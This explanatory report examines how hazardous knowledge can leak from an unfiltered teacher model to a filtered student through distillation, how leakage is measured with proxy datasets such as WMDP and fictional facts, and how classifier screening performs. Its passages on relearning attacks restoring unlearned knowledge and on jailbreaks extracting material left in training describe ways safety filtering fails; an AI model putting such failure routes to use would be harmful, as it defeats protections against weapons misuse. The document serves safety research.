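# Screening a teacher model's text versus distilling from its probabilities: how hazardous knowledge reaches the student

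## What does the student receive in each kind of distillation?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually bigger and costs more to run. The student gains a good part of the teacher's ability, so companies use distillation to make small language models that run on phones, laptops and cheap servers.

A student can acquire hazardous knowledge from its teacher along with ability. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, from a model's training data in the hope that the model will never learn it. But a student learns from its teacher as well as from its own training text. If the teacher learned the material, the student may pick it up from the teacher despite the filtering, which is called leakage. Whether anyone can intercept the knowledge depends first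 on the form of the teacher's output.

### Logits, probabilities and temperature

A language model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, called a logit. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 holds about 262,000 tokens, as the company's Gemma Team reports in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so a single prediction of that model consists of 262,000 logits. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

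P_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The model generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Suppose a teacher has learned that the caterpillar of the Velmora moth, an imaginary insect, eats only fennel. A developer wants to keep this fact from the student and has deleted every document that mentions it from the student's data. Both models are given the words "Velmora caterpillars eat", and for simplicity, their vocabulary has only five tokens that could come next.

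| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's probability before distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves | 4 | 70.3% | 49.7% | 80% |
| fennel | 3 | 25.9% | 30.1% | 5% |
| clover | 0 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 5% |
| nettle | 0 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 5% |
| moss | 0 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 5% |

The teacher's most probable token is "leaves", because most sentences about caterpillars continue that way. The fact is reflected in the probability of the second most probable token, "fennel", which is twenty times that of any other plant. The student's data contains no trace of the fact, and the student assigns equal probability to the four plants.

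### Why developers distil

Training on a teacher's probabilities goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks, or averages of many networks, and were too expensive to serve to large numbers of users. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained a small network on the large one's probabilities, now usually called soft labels. Unlike an ordinary label, which gives only the right answer, a soft label also shows how plausible each wrong answer is, so the student can learn from fewer examples.

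"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. In another run, the student's training set contained no images of a 3, but the student still recognised most of the 3s in the test.

Saving computation is still the main reason to distill. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with the four-stage training that the company's flagship models get after learning to predict text. Distillation gave small models better results in a tenth of the GPU hours.

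### Sampled text

In sampled-text distillation the teacher writes, and the student trains on the result as it would on any other text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation: train a teacher, have it translate the training set, then train the student on those translations. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

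L_text = −Σ_t log Q(y_t | c_t)

where y_t is token number t in the teacher's text, c_t is everything that comes before it, and Q is the student's probability. The loss is high when the student's probability for the teacher's next token is low. Ideally the student would learn from every sentence the teacher might produce, in proportion to its probability. Nobody can list all those sentences, so Kim and Rush kept a single one for each input, roughly the teacher's most probable. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) gives this approximation as −log Q(ŷ), with ŷ standing for that one output. Developers of chat models more often let the teacher draw its outputs at random.

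In the moth example, about seven in ten of the teacher's samples would end in "leaves" and about one in four in "fennel". The student has to estimate the probability of "fennel" from however many sentences it gets, because it never receives the exact figure of 25.9%.

This is the pipeline that suits a hazard classifier, a model that scores text for dangerous content. In text screening, the classifier scores the teacher's writing before the student trains on it, and the developer drops whatever it flags. Everything the teacher passes on goes through the classifier as readable text, though that doesn't establish how much a real classifier would catch. If the classifier caught every sentence about fennel, "leaves" would make up 95% of the remaining samples and the few plants they named would all be wrong.

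### Next-token probabilities

In logit distillation the student tries to match the teacher's whole set of next-token probabilities. That requires a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero only when the two agree. It comes in two directions. With P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's,

forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

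reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ_x Q(x) log (Q(x) / P(x))

The sums run over all tokens x. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. For the numbers in the table (at T = 1, with natural logarithms), the forward KL is 0.28 and the reverse KL is 0.22. Fennel contributes 0.42 to the forward sum, by far the largest term, and −0.08 to the reverse sum, where its weight is the student's 5%. This difference matters most when the teacher scores text the student wrote.

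Logit distillation ordinarily uses the forward direction, added up over all positions in a text:

L_logit = Σ_t KL(P(· | c_t) ‖ Q(· | c_t))

The dot stands for the whole vocabulary. The forward KL is the cross-entropy, −Σ_x P(x) log Q(x), plus a term that depends only on the teacher, which training can ignore. The sampled-text loss for one token y is −log Q(y), and the cross-entropy is the average of this loss when the teacher draws y. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same target probabilities. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the relation in terms of estimation, with each token of teacher text being one draw from those probabilities and full logits giving the complete list. Since a long context hardly ever occurs twice, a student that learns from text typically gets one draw where the other student gets the entire column of the table.

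Hinton and colleagues applied the same raised temperature to teacher and student during training, then returned the student to T = 1. At T = 1 the very small probabilities barely affect the loss, although their ratios hold much of what the teacher has learned. In the table, T = 2 lifts clover, nettle and moss from 1.3% to 6.7%. At very high temperatures the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by adding a second loss, with a lower weight, on the correct answer, which for a language model is the next token in the text.

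The text can come from any source, including the teacher, but in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of documents, most of it comes from the web. A hazard classifier can screen those documents before the teacher processes them. Suppose one of them contains the sentence "Velmora caterpillars eat leaves". Any reasonable classifier would let it through. The student's target for the last word then gives "fennel" a probability of 25.9%, although that word appears nowhere in the training text and the teacher has written nothing to screen. Some developers keep only the top few tokens to save storage, but this may not help. With the top two, the target becomes 73% "leaves" and 27% "fennel".

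### Hidden states

Between reading the text and producing logits, a network computes a long vector of numbers at each layer for each token. These vectors are its internal activations, or hidden states. In hidden-state distillation the student learns to reproduce them. A simple form of the loss is the squared distance

L_hidden = Σ_t ‖A h_S(t) − h_T(t)‖²

where h_T(t) and h_S(t) are the teacher's and the student's vectors at position t. The two models usually have vectors of different lengths, so training also fits a matrix A that converts one into the other. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, give a more general form, in which both vectors may pass through a transformation and the developer chooses the measure of similarity. They trace the idea to a method called FitNets, which gave the student "hints" from the teacher's middle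 layers. Its attraction, in their account, is that the final output contains little about the steps that led to it.

A student trained on the teacher's last hidden states would receive, at the word "eat", a vector of thousands of numbers such as 0.8, −1.9 and 0.3, none of them tied to a particular token. The vector still contains the fact about fennel, because the network computes its logits from it by a fixed calculation. Anyone with the vector and the teacher's output layer can therefore recover the probability of every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that storing full logits for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens was prohibitive, so engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek stored the teachers' last hidden states and rebuilt the logits during training as needed. As in logit distillation, a hazard classifier can read the documents that go into the teacher but not the output, which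 isn't text.

### The teacher's probabilities on the student's own writing

A student that has only ever continued somebody else's text may do badly once it has to continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write. The teacher then processes the student's text, and its probabilities at each position are the training signal. With reverse KL the loss is

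L_on-policy = E_(y∼Q) Σ_t KL(Q(· | c_t) ‖ P(· | c_t))

where E_(y∼Q) means the average over texts y that the student writes. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, calls reverse KL a principled default here, because it is by definition an average over the student's own outputs. Other choices are possible, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes earlier work that scored student-written text with forward KL. Zhang also separates two decisions that the usual names run together: who produces the text, and how much the teacher returns at each position.

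The second decision makes a large difference to what the student receives. In the minimal version, the teacher returns one number per position, its probability for the token the student wrote. The loss at that position is then log (Q(y) / P(y)), and *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the fact that this quantity, averaged over the student's draws, equals the reverse KL. If the student writes "clover", the loss is log (0.05 / 0.013), about 1.36, and training makes clover less likely. As Zhang notes, such feedback suppresses a token without specifying what should replace it, so the student can't tell from this number that fennel should become more likely. One time in twenty, the student writes "fennel" by chance, the loss is −1.64, and training makes fennel more likely. In the full-vocabulary version, the teacher returns its probability for every token at each position, whatever the student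 wrote.

A hazard classifier can read the prompts and the student's drafts, but both may contain nothing hazardous, because the student writes the drafts before it has the hazardous knowledge and the teacher contributes only probabilities.

### Which developers use which kind

Anyone who can query a model can collect its text, but many closed-model APIs do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* points out. Outsiders who distil from a closed model are therefore mostly limited to sampled text. A company that distils from its own model, or from one with public weights, can use any of the four.

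Google's Gemma team trained the smaller *Gemma 2* (2024) models on the teacher's probability for each token given its context, and noted that Gemini 1.5 had also used distillation. All Gemma 3 models were distilled in pre-training. At each position, the team sampled 256 tokens weighted by the teacher's probabilities, set the probability of every other token to zero and rescaled. A token with a probability of 26%, like fennel in the example, would almost always be among the 256. The team also used distillation in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with a large instruction-tuned model as the teacher. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not describe distillation, but it refers to pre-training and post-training similar to Gemma 3's, so Gemma 4 probably learned in the same way.

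The Qwen team trained the six smaller Qwen3 models with two kinds of distillation. The models first trained on text from larger teachers. In the second stage, called on-policy distillation, they wrote their own answers and were trained to match their logits to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to merge their abilities into one student. The student was trained to minimise a weighted sum of reverse KLs, one for each specialist. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning used to train the previous model. DeepSeek rejected the one-number version because its noisy estimates often made training unstable. Instead, it had the student match the teachers' probabilities across the full vocabulary, for "faithful distillation of the teachers' knowledge".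 Zhang lists two other Chinese model families, MiMo and GLM-5, among the users of on-policy methods. None of these accounts describes training the student to match hidden states, which DeepSeek stores only as a compact substitute for logits.

Mistral chose its teacher models by how well the student performed. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the mid-sized Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pre-training than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but in post-training the students benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1.

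### Why a filtered student may have an unfiltered teacher

A developer might filter the student's data but still use a teacher trained on unfiltered data, partly for performance. Filters remove some harmless science along with the dangerous material, so a filtered teacher could well be weaker in biology or chemistry, where the developer wants the student to be good. The teacher also often exists already, and training another large model from scratch on filtered data could easily cost more than training the student. The two models may also face different risks. A teacher that stays on the company's servers can be protected by refusals, monitoring and access controls. If the student's weights are public, anyone can remove such protections, so it is safest for the student not to have the knowledge at all. A developer may also just assume that clean training text makes a clean student. Companies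 don't publish enough to show how common this pairing is. The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports both describe filtering training data for unsafe content, a broader aim than removing hazardous knowledge, but neither states whether the teacher's own data went through the same filters.

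## How can leakage be measured without dangerous knowledge?

Nearly everything researchers use to study leakage is harmless, like the moth and its fennel. An experiment with dangerous knowledge would need a teacher that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, plus a list of questions with the right answers. Publishing either would help the people the filtering is supposed to hinder. Some developers run such tests in private, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this secrecy holds back research on reducing the risk.

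Published work tends to use a proxy domain, meaning harmless or invented knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. Researchers make sure the teacher has this knowledge, keep it out of the student's data, and test the student for it after distillation.

Measuring leakage with harmless material works only if the student doesn't already know the material and can't guess it. The first condition is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, illustrate the second with the founding of the World Health Organization. General knowledge rules out a date a million years ago, but hardly anyone could deduce that the year was 1948 rather than 1949, so only a question about the exact year shows whether a model has the fact. The researcher also needs many questions with clear answers, because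 the effect may be small.

### Choosing a proxy domain

Random associations come closest to ruling out guesses. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random inputs with random labels. No rule connects the two, so a student that beats chance on pairs outside its own training set can only have learned them from the teacher. Deeb and Roger made up names and gave each a random birth year. To check whether some birth years could be inferred from others, they trained a model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score on four-option questions was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Such data can show that a channel carries information, but it has little in common with virology, where a model that knows some facts can infer others.

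Invented people and events look more like ordinary knowledge, but they are also easier to guess, because a language model usually writes them and tends to repeat the same patterns. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors. In an early version, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with "tides" or "shadows" in the title, so the researchers specified details such as birth years and genres in advance. The final set still contains patterns that a model can learn. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model that predates TOFU on up to 500 multiple-choice questions from the set, and its score rose on held-back questions about other imaginary authors.

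Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had a model write documents about imaginary events, in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and so on. This format suits research on leakage because a text classifier needs documents to screen. To remove guessable questions, the same model answered each one with and without the document, and the multiple-choice tests used only those it couldn't answer without it. Even so, models trained on documents about two-thirds of the events also improved on questions about the remaining third, almost as much as on questions about the events they had trained on. Training on ordinary web text alone produced no such gain, so the gain must have come from the fictional documents, perhaps from their style or from details that recur across events. A student could make the same gain by learning only how its teacher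 tends to invent things.

Testing the student on real events from after its training data ends avoids the artificial style of invented facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used random lookup tables and also collected 809 questions on facts from 2026. Their student could already answer 11.25% of the questions. Such a set goes out of date quickly, because later models will have been trained on news of those events.

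Some of what developers want to withhold is a skill. Researchers can imitate this by withholding a harmless skill, such as a whole language or a kind of calculation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with Korean and with multiplication and division. The student may work out part of the skill from what it is allowed to learn, and measuring how much requires comparing it with a model trained without the skill.

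The closest stand-in for hazardous knowledge in the open literature is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built. Specialists wrote its four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to cover the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question may cover just one of these. Li and colleagues removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The first version had 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

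Researchers have to train a model on TOFU's fictional authors, whereas ordinary models already know much of what WMDP covers from pre-training, as *ICCU* points out. This makes WMDP a more realistic test, because a real teacher would have learned the material the same way. But an ordinary student would know it too, so the researcher has to train one from scratch on filtered data. Some WMDP questions can also be answered without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, while an unfiltered model trained on the relevant science scored about 50%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second set of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options together and its answer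 is the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

### Matched teachers and the leakage fraction

A full experiment needs a teacher that has the withheld knowledge and a control teacher that lacks it but has the same architecture and amount of training. Each teacher trains a student, and the two students start from identical weights and receive equal data and computation. To compare sampled-text distillation with logit distillation, the researcher trains one such pair of students for each method.

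O'Brien and colleagues trained a suitable pair of teachers, although they were studying filtering and did not distil from them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered model saw some of its data twice to make up for the deleted documents. Fine-tuning the facts into a copy of an existing model takes less compute than training two large models from scratch. The control teacher should then get the same amount of fine-tuning on other text. If the facts come from fictional documents, the best control text is probably similar fiction about different events, so that the two teachers share a style and differ only in their facts.

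Suppose the four models get these invented scores on questions about the withheld facts:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% |
| Control teacher | 30% |
| Student | 45% |
| Control student | 28% |

The leakage fraction is the student's advantage over the control student, divided by the teacher's advantage over the control teacher:

leakage fraction = (student − control student) / (teacher − control teacher) = (45 − 28) / (80 − 30) = 0.34

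By this test's measure, the student has picked up about a third of the teacher's extra knowledge. Lucky guesses need no correction. A model that knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest scores 0.25 + 0.75k on average. Subtracting the scores cancels the 0.25, and dividing the differences cancels the 0.75, which leaves the ratio of the differences in k. A shortcut such as picking the longest answer cancels only if both models in a pair use it equally.

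The fraction may be low because the student is too small to hold the material. Training another copy of the student directly on the withheld facts would show whether this is so. If that copy reached only 50%, a student at 45% would have learned most of what it could.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure. It counts the training examples that the teacher and student both memorised but a baseline model did not, and finds that the student inherited 18 of 1,955, or 0.9%.

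Comparing the student with its own score before distillation saves money but can overstate leakage. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions with four options each. In one run, distilling from this teacher raised the student's score from 26.26% to 29.80%. But distilling from a clean teacher, which had not trained on the questions, raised it to 28.28%, so more than half of the gain would have happened anyway.

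### Sampling error

In correct answers, those three scores are 52, 59 and 56. The teacher's special knowledge was thus worth three questions, which could easily be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions somebody might have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

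SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 25% score on 198 questions is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction. The difference between two models' scores is less certain, since both scores have errors. The two student models in Mansurov and colleagues' paper differ by 1.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.6 points if the errors are independent.

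The two students' scores usually aren't independent, because both students answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the students on each question. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.6 points to about 3.2. Related questions raise the standard error, because twenty questions about one imaginary author provide less information than twenty about unrelated people. On one popular benchmark, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error.

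The leakage fraction combines four uncertain scores. On a test of 198 independent questions, the invented result of 0.34 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.54. With 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP's biology part, the interval would shrink to between 0.26 and 0.42. These intervals don't include variation between training runs. Two students that differ only in their random seed can get different scores, so a careful study trains several of each kind.

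### The relearning test

Even a very large test may miss something the student has learned. Suppose a student exactly matches its teacher's probabilities on the moth, with 70.3% for "leaves" and 25.9% for "fennel". If the researcher asks what the caterpillar eats, the student will most likely answer "leaves" and be marked wrong. But it will pick fennel if given a choice of fennel, clover, nettle and moss.

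A model's weights can also contain knowledge that doesn't show up in its text or its probabilities. This is a familiar problem in unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a model. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which unlearning cut a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five samples of other material that the unlearning was meant to preserve brought it back to 62.4%. Five samples can't teach a model hundreds of answers about biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Lee and colleagues took a model with an unwanted capability and trained it to produce almost the same outputs as a model that had never had it. When they fine-tuned both on the missing material, the first relearned it much faster.

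In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model on removed material and measure how fast the capability returns. The fine-tuning could itself teach the answers, so Deeb and Roger split the facts at random into two groups, train on the first and test only on the second. If the facts are independent, any knowledge of the second group must already have been in the weights. They divide the resulting accuracy by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pre-training, the ratio was at least 88% with every unlearning method they tried. Even if no knowledge remained, the ratio would stay above zero, because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right.

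The speed of relearning is hard to interpret on its own. If a capability returns after 300 steps, the model may have had it all along, or the capability may be easy to learn. A study of leakage can distinguish these by comparing the student with the control student. The researcher fine-tunes both on the same facts and tracks their accuracy on the remaining facts. If the student becomes more accurate than the control, it had received something from its teacher that the first test didn't detect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends comparing accuracies after relearning, since the size of the improvement means little when two models start from different scores.

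The result also depends on what material the researcher uses for fine-tuning and how long the fine-tuning lasts. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer samples when the fine-tuning material has the same format as the material used for unlearning. A short test may therefore underestimate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted fine-tuning after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

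Relearning does not always bring back hidden knowledge. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), 1,000 steps of relearning on two of five removed topics restored only 9 of 60 answers on the other three. There is also reason to expect less recovery in a student that starts from random weights than in an unlearned model, because the student has only ever had what its teacher passed on, while the unlearned model once had the full capability.

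### From proxy facts to real hazards

These tests leave out much of what makes knowledge dangerous. Producing a pathogen takes laboratory technique, the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and many steps done in the right order. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues likewise describe the biology questions as a test of facts, and note that real assistance might require a model to interpret images and use tools. Skills may also leak at a different rate from facts. Tang and Yang varied the two separately and saw a large difference.

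How the teacher learned the material could also matter. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned random birthdays into a model and then applied three unlearning methods. With two of them, relearning recovered little, although the same methods had failed on facts from pre-training. Facts about imaginary authors, quickly added to a teacher, may likewise be a poor proxy for virology it learned from thousands of documents. But that experiment was about removing knowledge, and it's unclear whether facts added late would leak more or less than facts learned earlier.

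Unlike random birthdays, some real science can also be worked out by reasoning. A student trained only on permitted textbooks might deduce part of a dangerous method, but so would the control student, and the leakage fraction subtracts what they have in common. The fraction could therefore be close to zero even for a dangerous student. A developer should use the student's own score to decide whether to release a model, and the fraction to choose between distillation methods.

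Proxy domains are probably most useful for making that choice. If one method leaks more than another on random labels, invented people and WMDP, it is likely to leak more on real hazards too, at least for facts. The fraction itself carries over much less well, so 0.34 on imaginary authors would be a poor estimate for virology.

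## How is teacher-written text screened, and what gets through?

A teacher may write millions of samples for its student, so software has to do most of the screening. The best-documented pipelines screen web documents, but the same steps apply to text from a teacher.

### From the teacher's draft to the training set

The developer first collects prompts and has the teacher answer them. It helps to generate more text than the student needs, because screening will remove some. The choice of prompts limits the risk somewhat, since a teacher asked for Python exercises will rarely write about pathogens.

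A keyword filter then sorts the text using little compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the topics behind WMDP's biology questions. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "phage library". Documents containing two or more of the terms went on to a classifier, and the other roughly 92% went straight into the training set. In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents on hazardous topics, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

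In the moth example, a filter for the word "fennel" would flag thousands of recipes. Requiring "Velmora" as well solves that problem. But a teacher might write that the caterpillar of a certain rare moth lives on a feathery herb that tastes of aniseed, and the filter would miss it because the sentence contains neither word.

A classifier can do better because it considers context. It scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hazardous). O'Brien and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents. Almost all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite the hazardous ones as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. A classifier for teacher-written text needs similar preparation because a chatbot's answer looks little like a journal article.

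The developer then chooses a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline removed 2% of the documents in the last stage of pre-training. They also used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5%, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, settled on 0.939 for a filter at Anthropic. The two classifiers' scores aren't on a common scale, so Anthropic's higher threshold doesn't mean its filter was more lenient.

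Dropping a flagged sample is the simplest option, but it discards any useful science the sample contains. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrite unsafe text instead. A rewrite may leave part of the hazard in place, so it should go through the classifier again. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous sentences, putting a special marker in front of them and teaching the model to refuse. That may improve refusals, but the model still learns the material, and somebody could later extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to an older method of the same kind. For a student with public weights, marking would defeat the purpose of screening.

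The last step is an audit. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these contained the information they wanted to remove. Reading flagged documents can reveal false alarms but not misses, because the missed documents are among those the filter kept.

### What the error rates add up to

Suppose a teacher writes 10 million samples, of which 0.1% are hazardous. The pipeline catches 95% of the hazardous samples and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

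| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

The student trains on 500 hazardous samples, and the developer loses about 100,000 harmless ones. Only 8.7% of the removed samples are hazardous. The pipeline wrongly removes only 1% of harmless text, but there is so much harmless text that this 1% far outnumbers the hazardous samples.

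This is easy to overlook, because researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hazardous samples that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are hazardous. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless samples, the pipeline in the example would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.97. On the teacher's 10 million samples, its recall is the same, but its F1 score is 0.16. A high score on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how much harmless text a developer will lose.

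False alarms also fall mainly on subjects close to the hazard. If harmless biology makes up 2% of the samples and accounts for all the false alarms, the developer loses half of it. A lower threshold would catch some of the 500 missed samples but remove more harmless biology.

An auditor would struggle to find the 500, because only about one in 20,000 of the remaining samples is hazardous. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 60% chance of finding no hazardous ones. Reading the samples that scored just below the threshold should find more, but it would miss hazards that the classifier scored very low.

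Running a keyword filter before the classifier saves computation but lets more hazardous samples through. If the keyword filter catches 98% of hazardous samples and the classifier catches 95% of those, together they catch 93.1%, and 690 out of 10,000 get through. The developer could instead run both on every sample and drop whatever either one flags. If the two filters' errors were independent, only 10 hazardous samples would get through, but in practice two filters tend to miss the same samples. When Chen and colleagues added a list of hazardous names to their classifier in this way, the trade-off between safety and usefulness did not consistently improve, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

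The harm 500 samples can do depends on what they contain. A student could learn a method from 500 explanations of it, but may learn little from 500 passing mentions of different subjects.

### Documents, passages and tokens

The example treats each sample as a unit, but real samples can be long. If a textbook chapter has one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the chapter with that paragraph in it or remove the whole chapter.

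O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into passages because their classifier couldn't process them whole, and they removed a document if any of its passages scored above the threshold. This makes the filter less likely to miss a short hazardous passage in a long document, but more likely to remove a harmless document. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, independently of one another, the filter will remove 9.6% of harmless ten-passage documents. Removing only the flagged passages would keep the rest of the document, though the remaining text may make less sense.

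Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. One reason to filter at this level is that models can learn from very short stretches of text. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents, a few of which contained scraps of French, yet researchers could get it to produce basic French.

Tokens can be filtered by loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model still processes the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives it. Rathi and Radford labeled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features people can interpret, and then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can be a term from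 medicine or computer security.

Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered web text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents.

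The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents took about 30 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. A model trained with token removal took more than 7,000 times as much. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, however, the first few errors weakened the filter a great deal, and further errors had less effect. Raising recall from 95% to 99% may therefore help more than one would expect from a four-point gain. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training larger models, but the lower threshold also hurt performance on everything else.

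### How much filtering lowers hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is a much narrower target than medicine. Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. both used WMDP to test filters. Each group trained models from scratch, some on filtered web text and others on the same amount of unfiltered text.

| Study and test | Unfiltered model | Filtered models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% |
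| O'Brien and colleagues, biology, multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% | 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% | 25% |

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between a third and a half of it on the multiple-choice questions and practically all of it on the other set. The filtered models may have done better on multiple choice because they could still compare the options and rule some out. Neither group found much damage to general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so the added computation is not a strong reason to skip filtering.

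But their filters were far from precise. The stricter version removed 8 to 9% of all documents, many of which must have been harmless. This may be part of why it worked, because a model that has read little about viruses in general will struggle to answer questions about dangerous ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from several studies that filtering works for entire fields of science and engineering but not for more niche topics. Filtering is therefore harder for a developer who wants a student that is good at biology but ignorant of one small part of it.

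Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Of the six ways they compared to detect hazardous text, a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, had the highest F1 score, at 0.96. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to check only the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model they trained on the text left after this two-step filtering scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone, which had an F1 score of 0.94, gave the reduction in the table.

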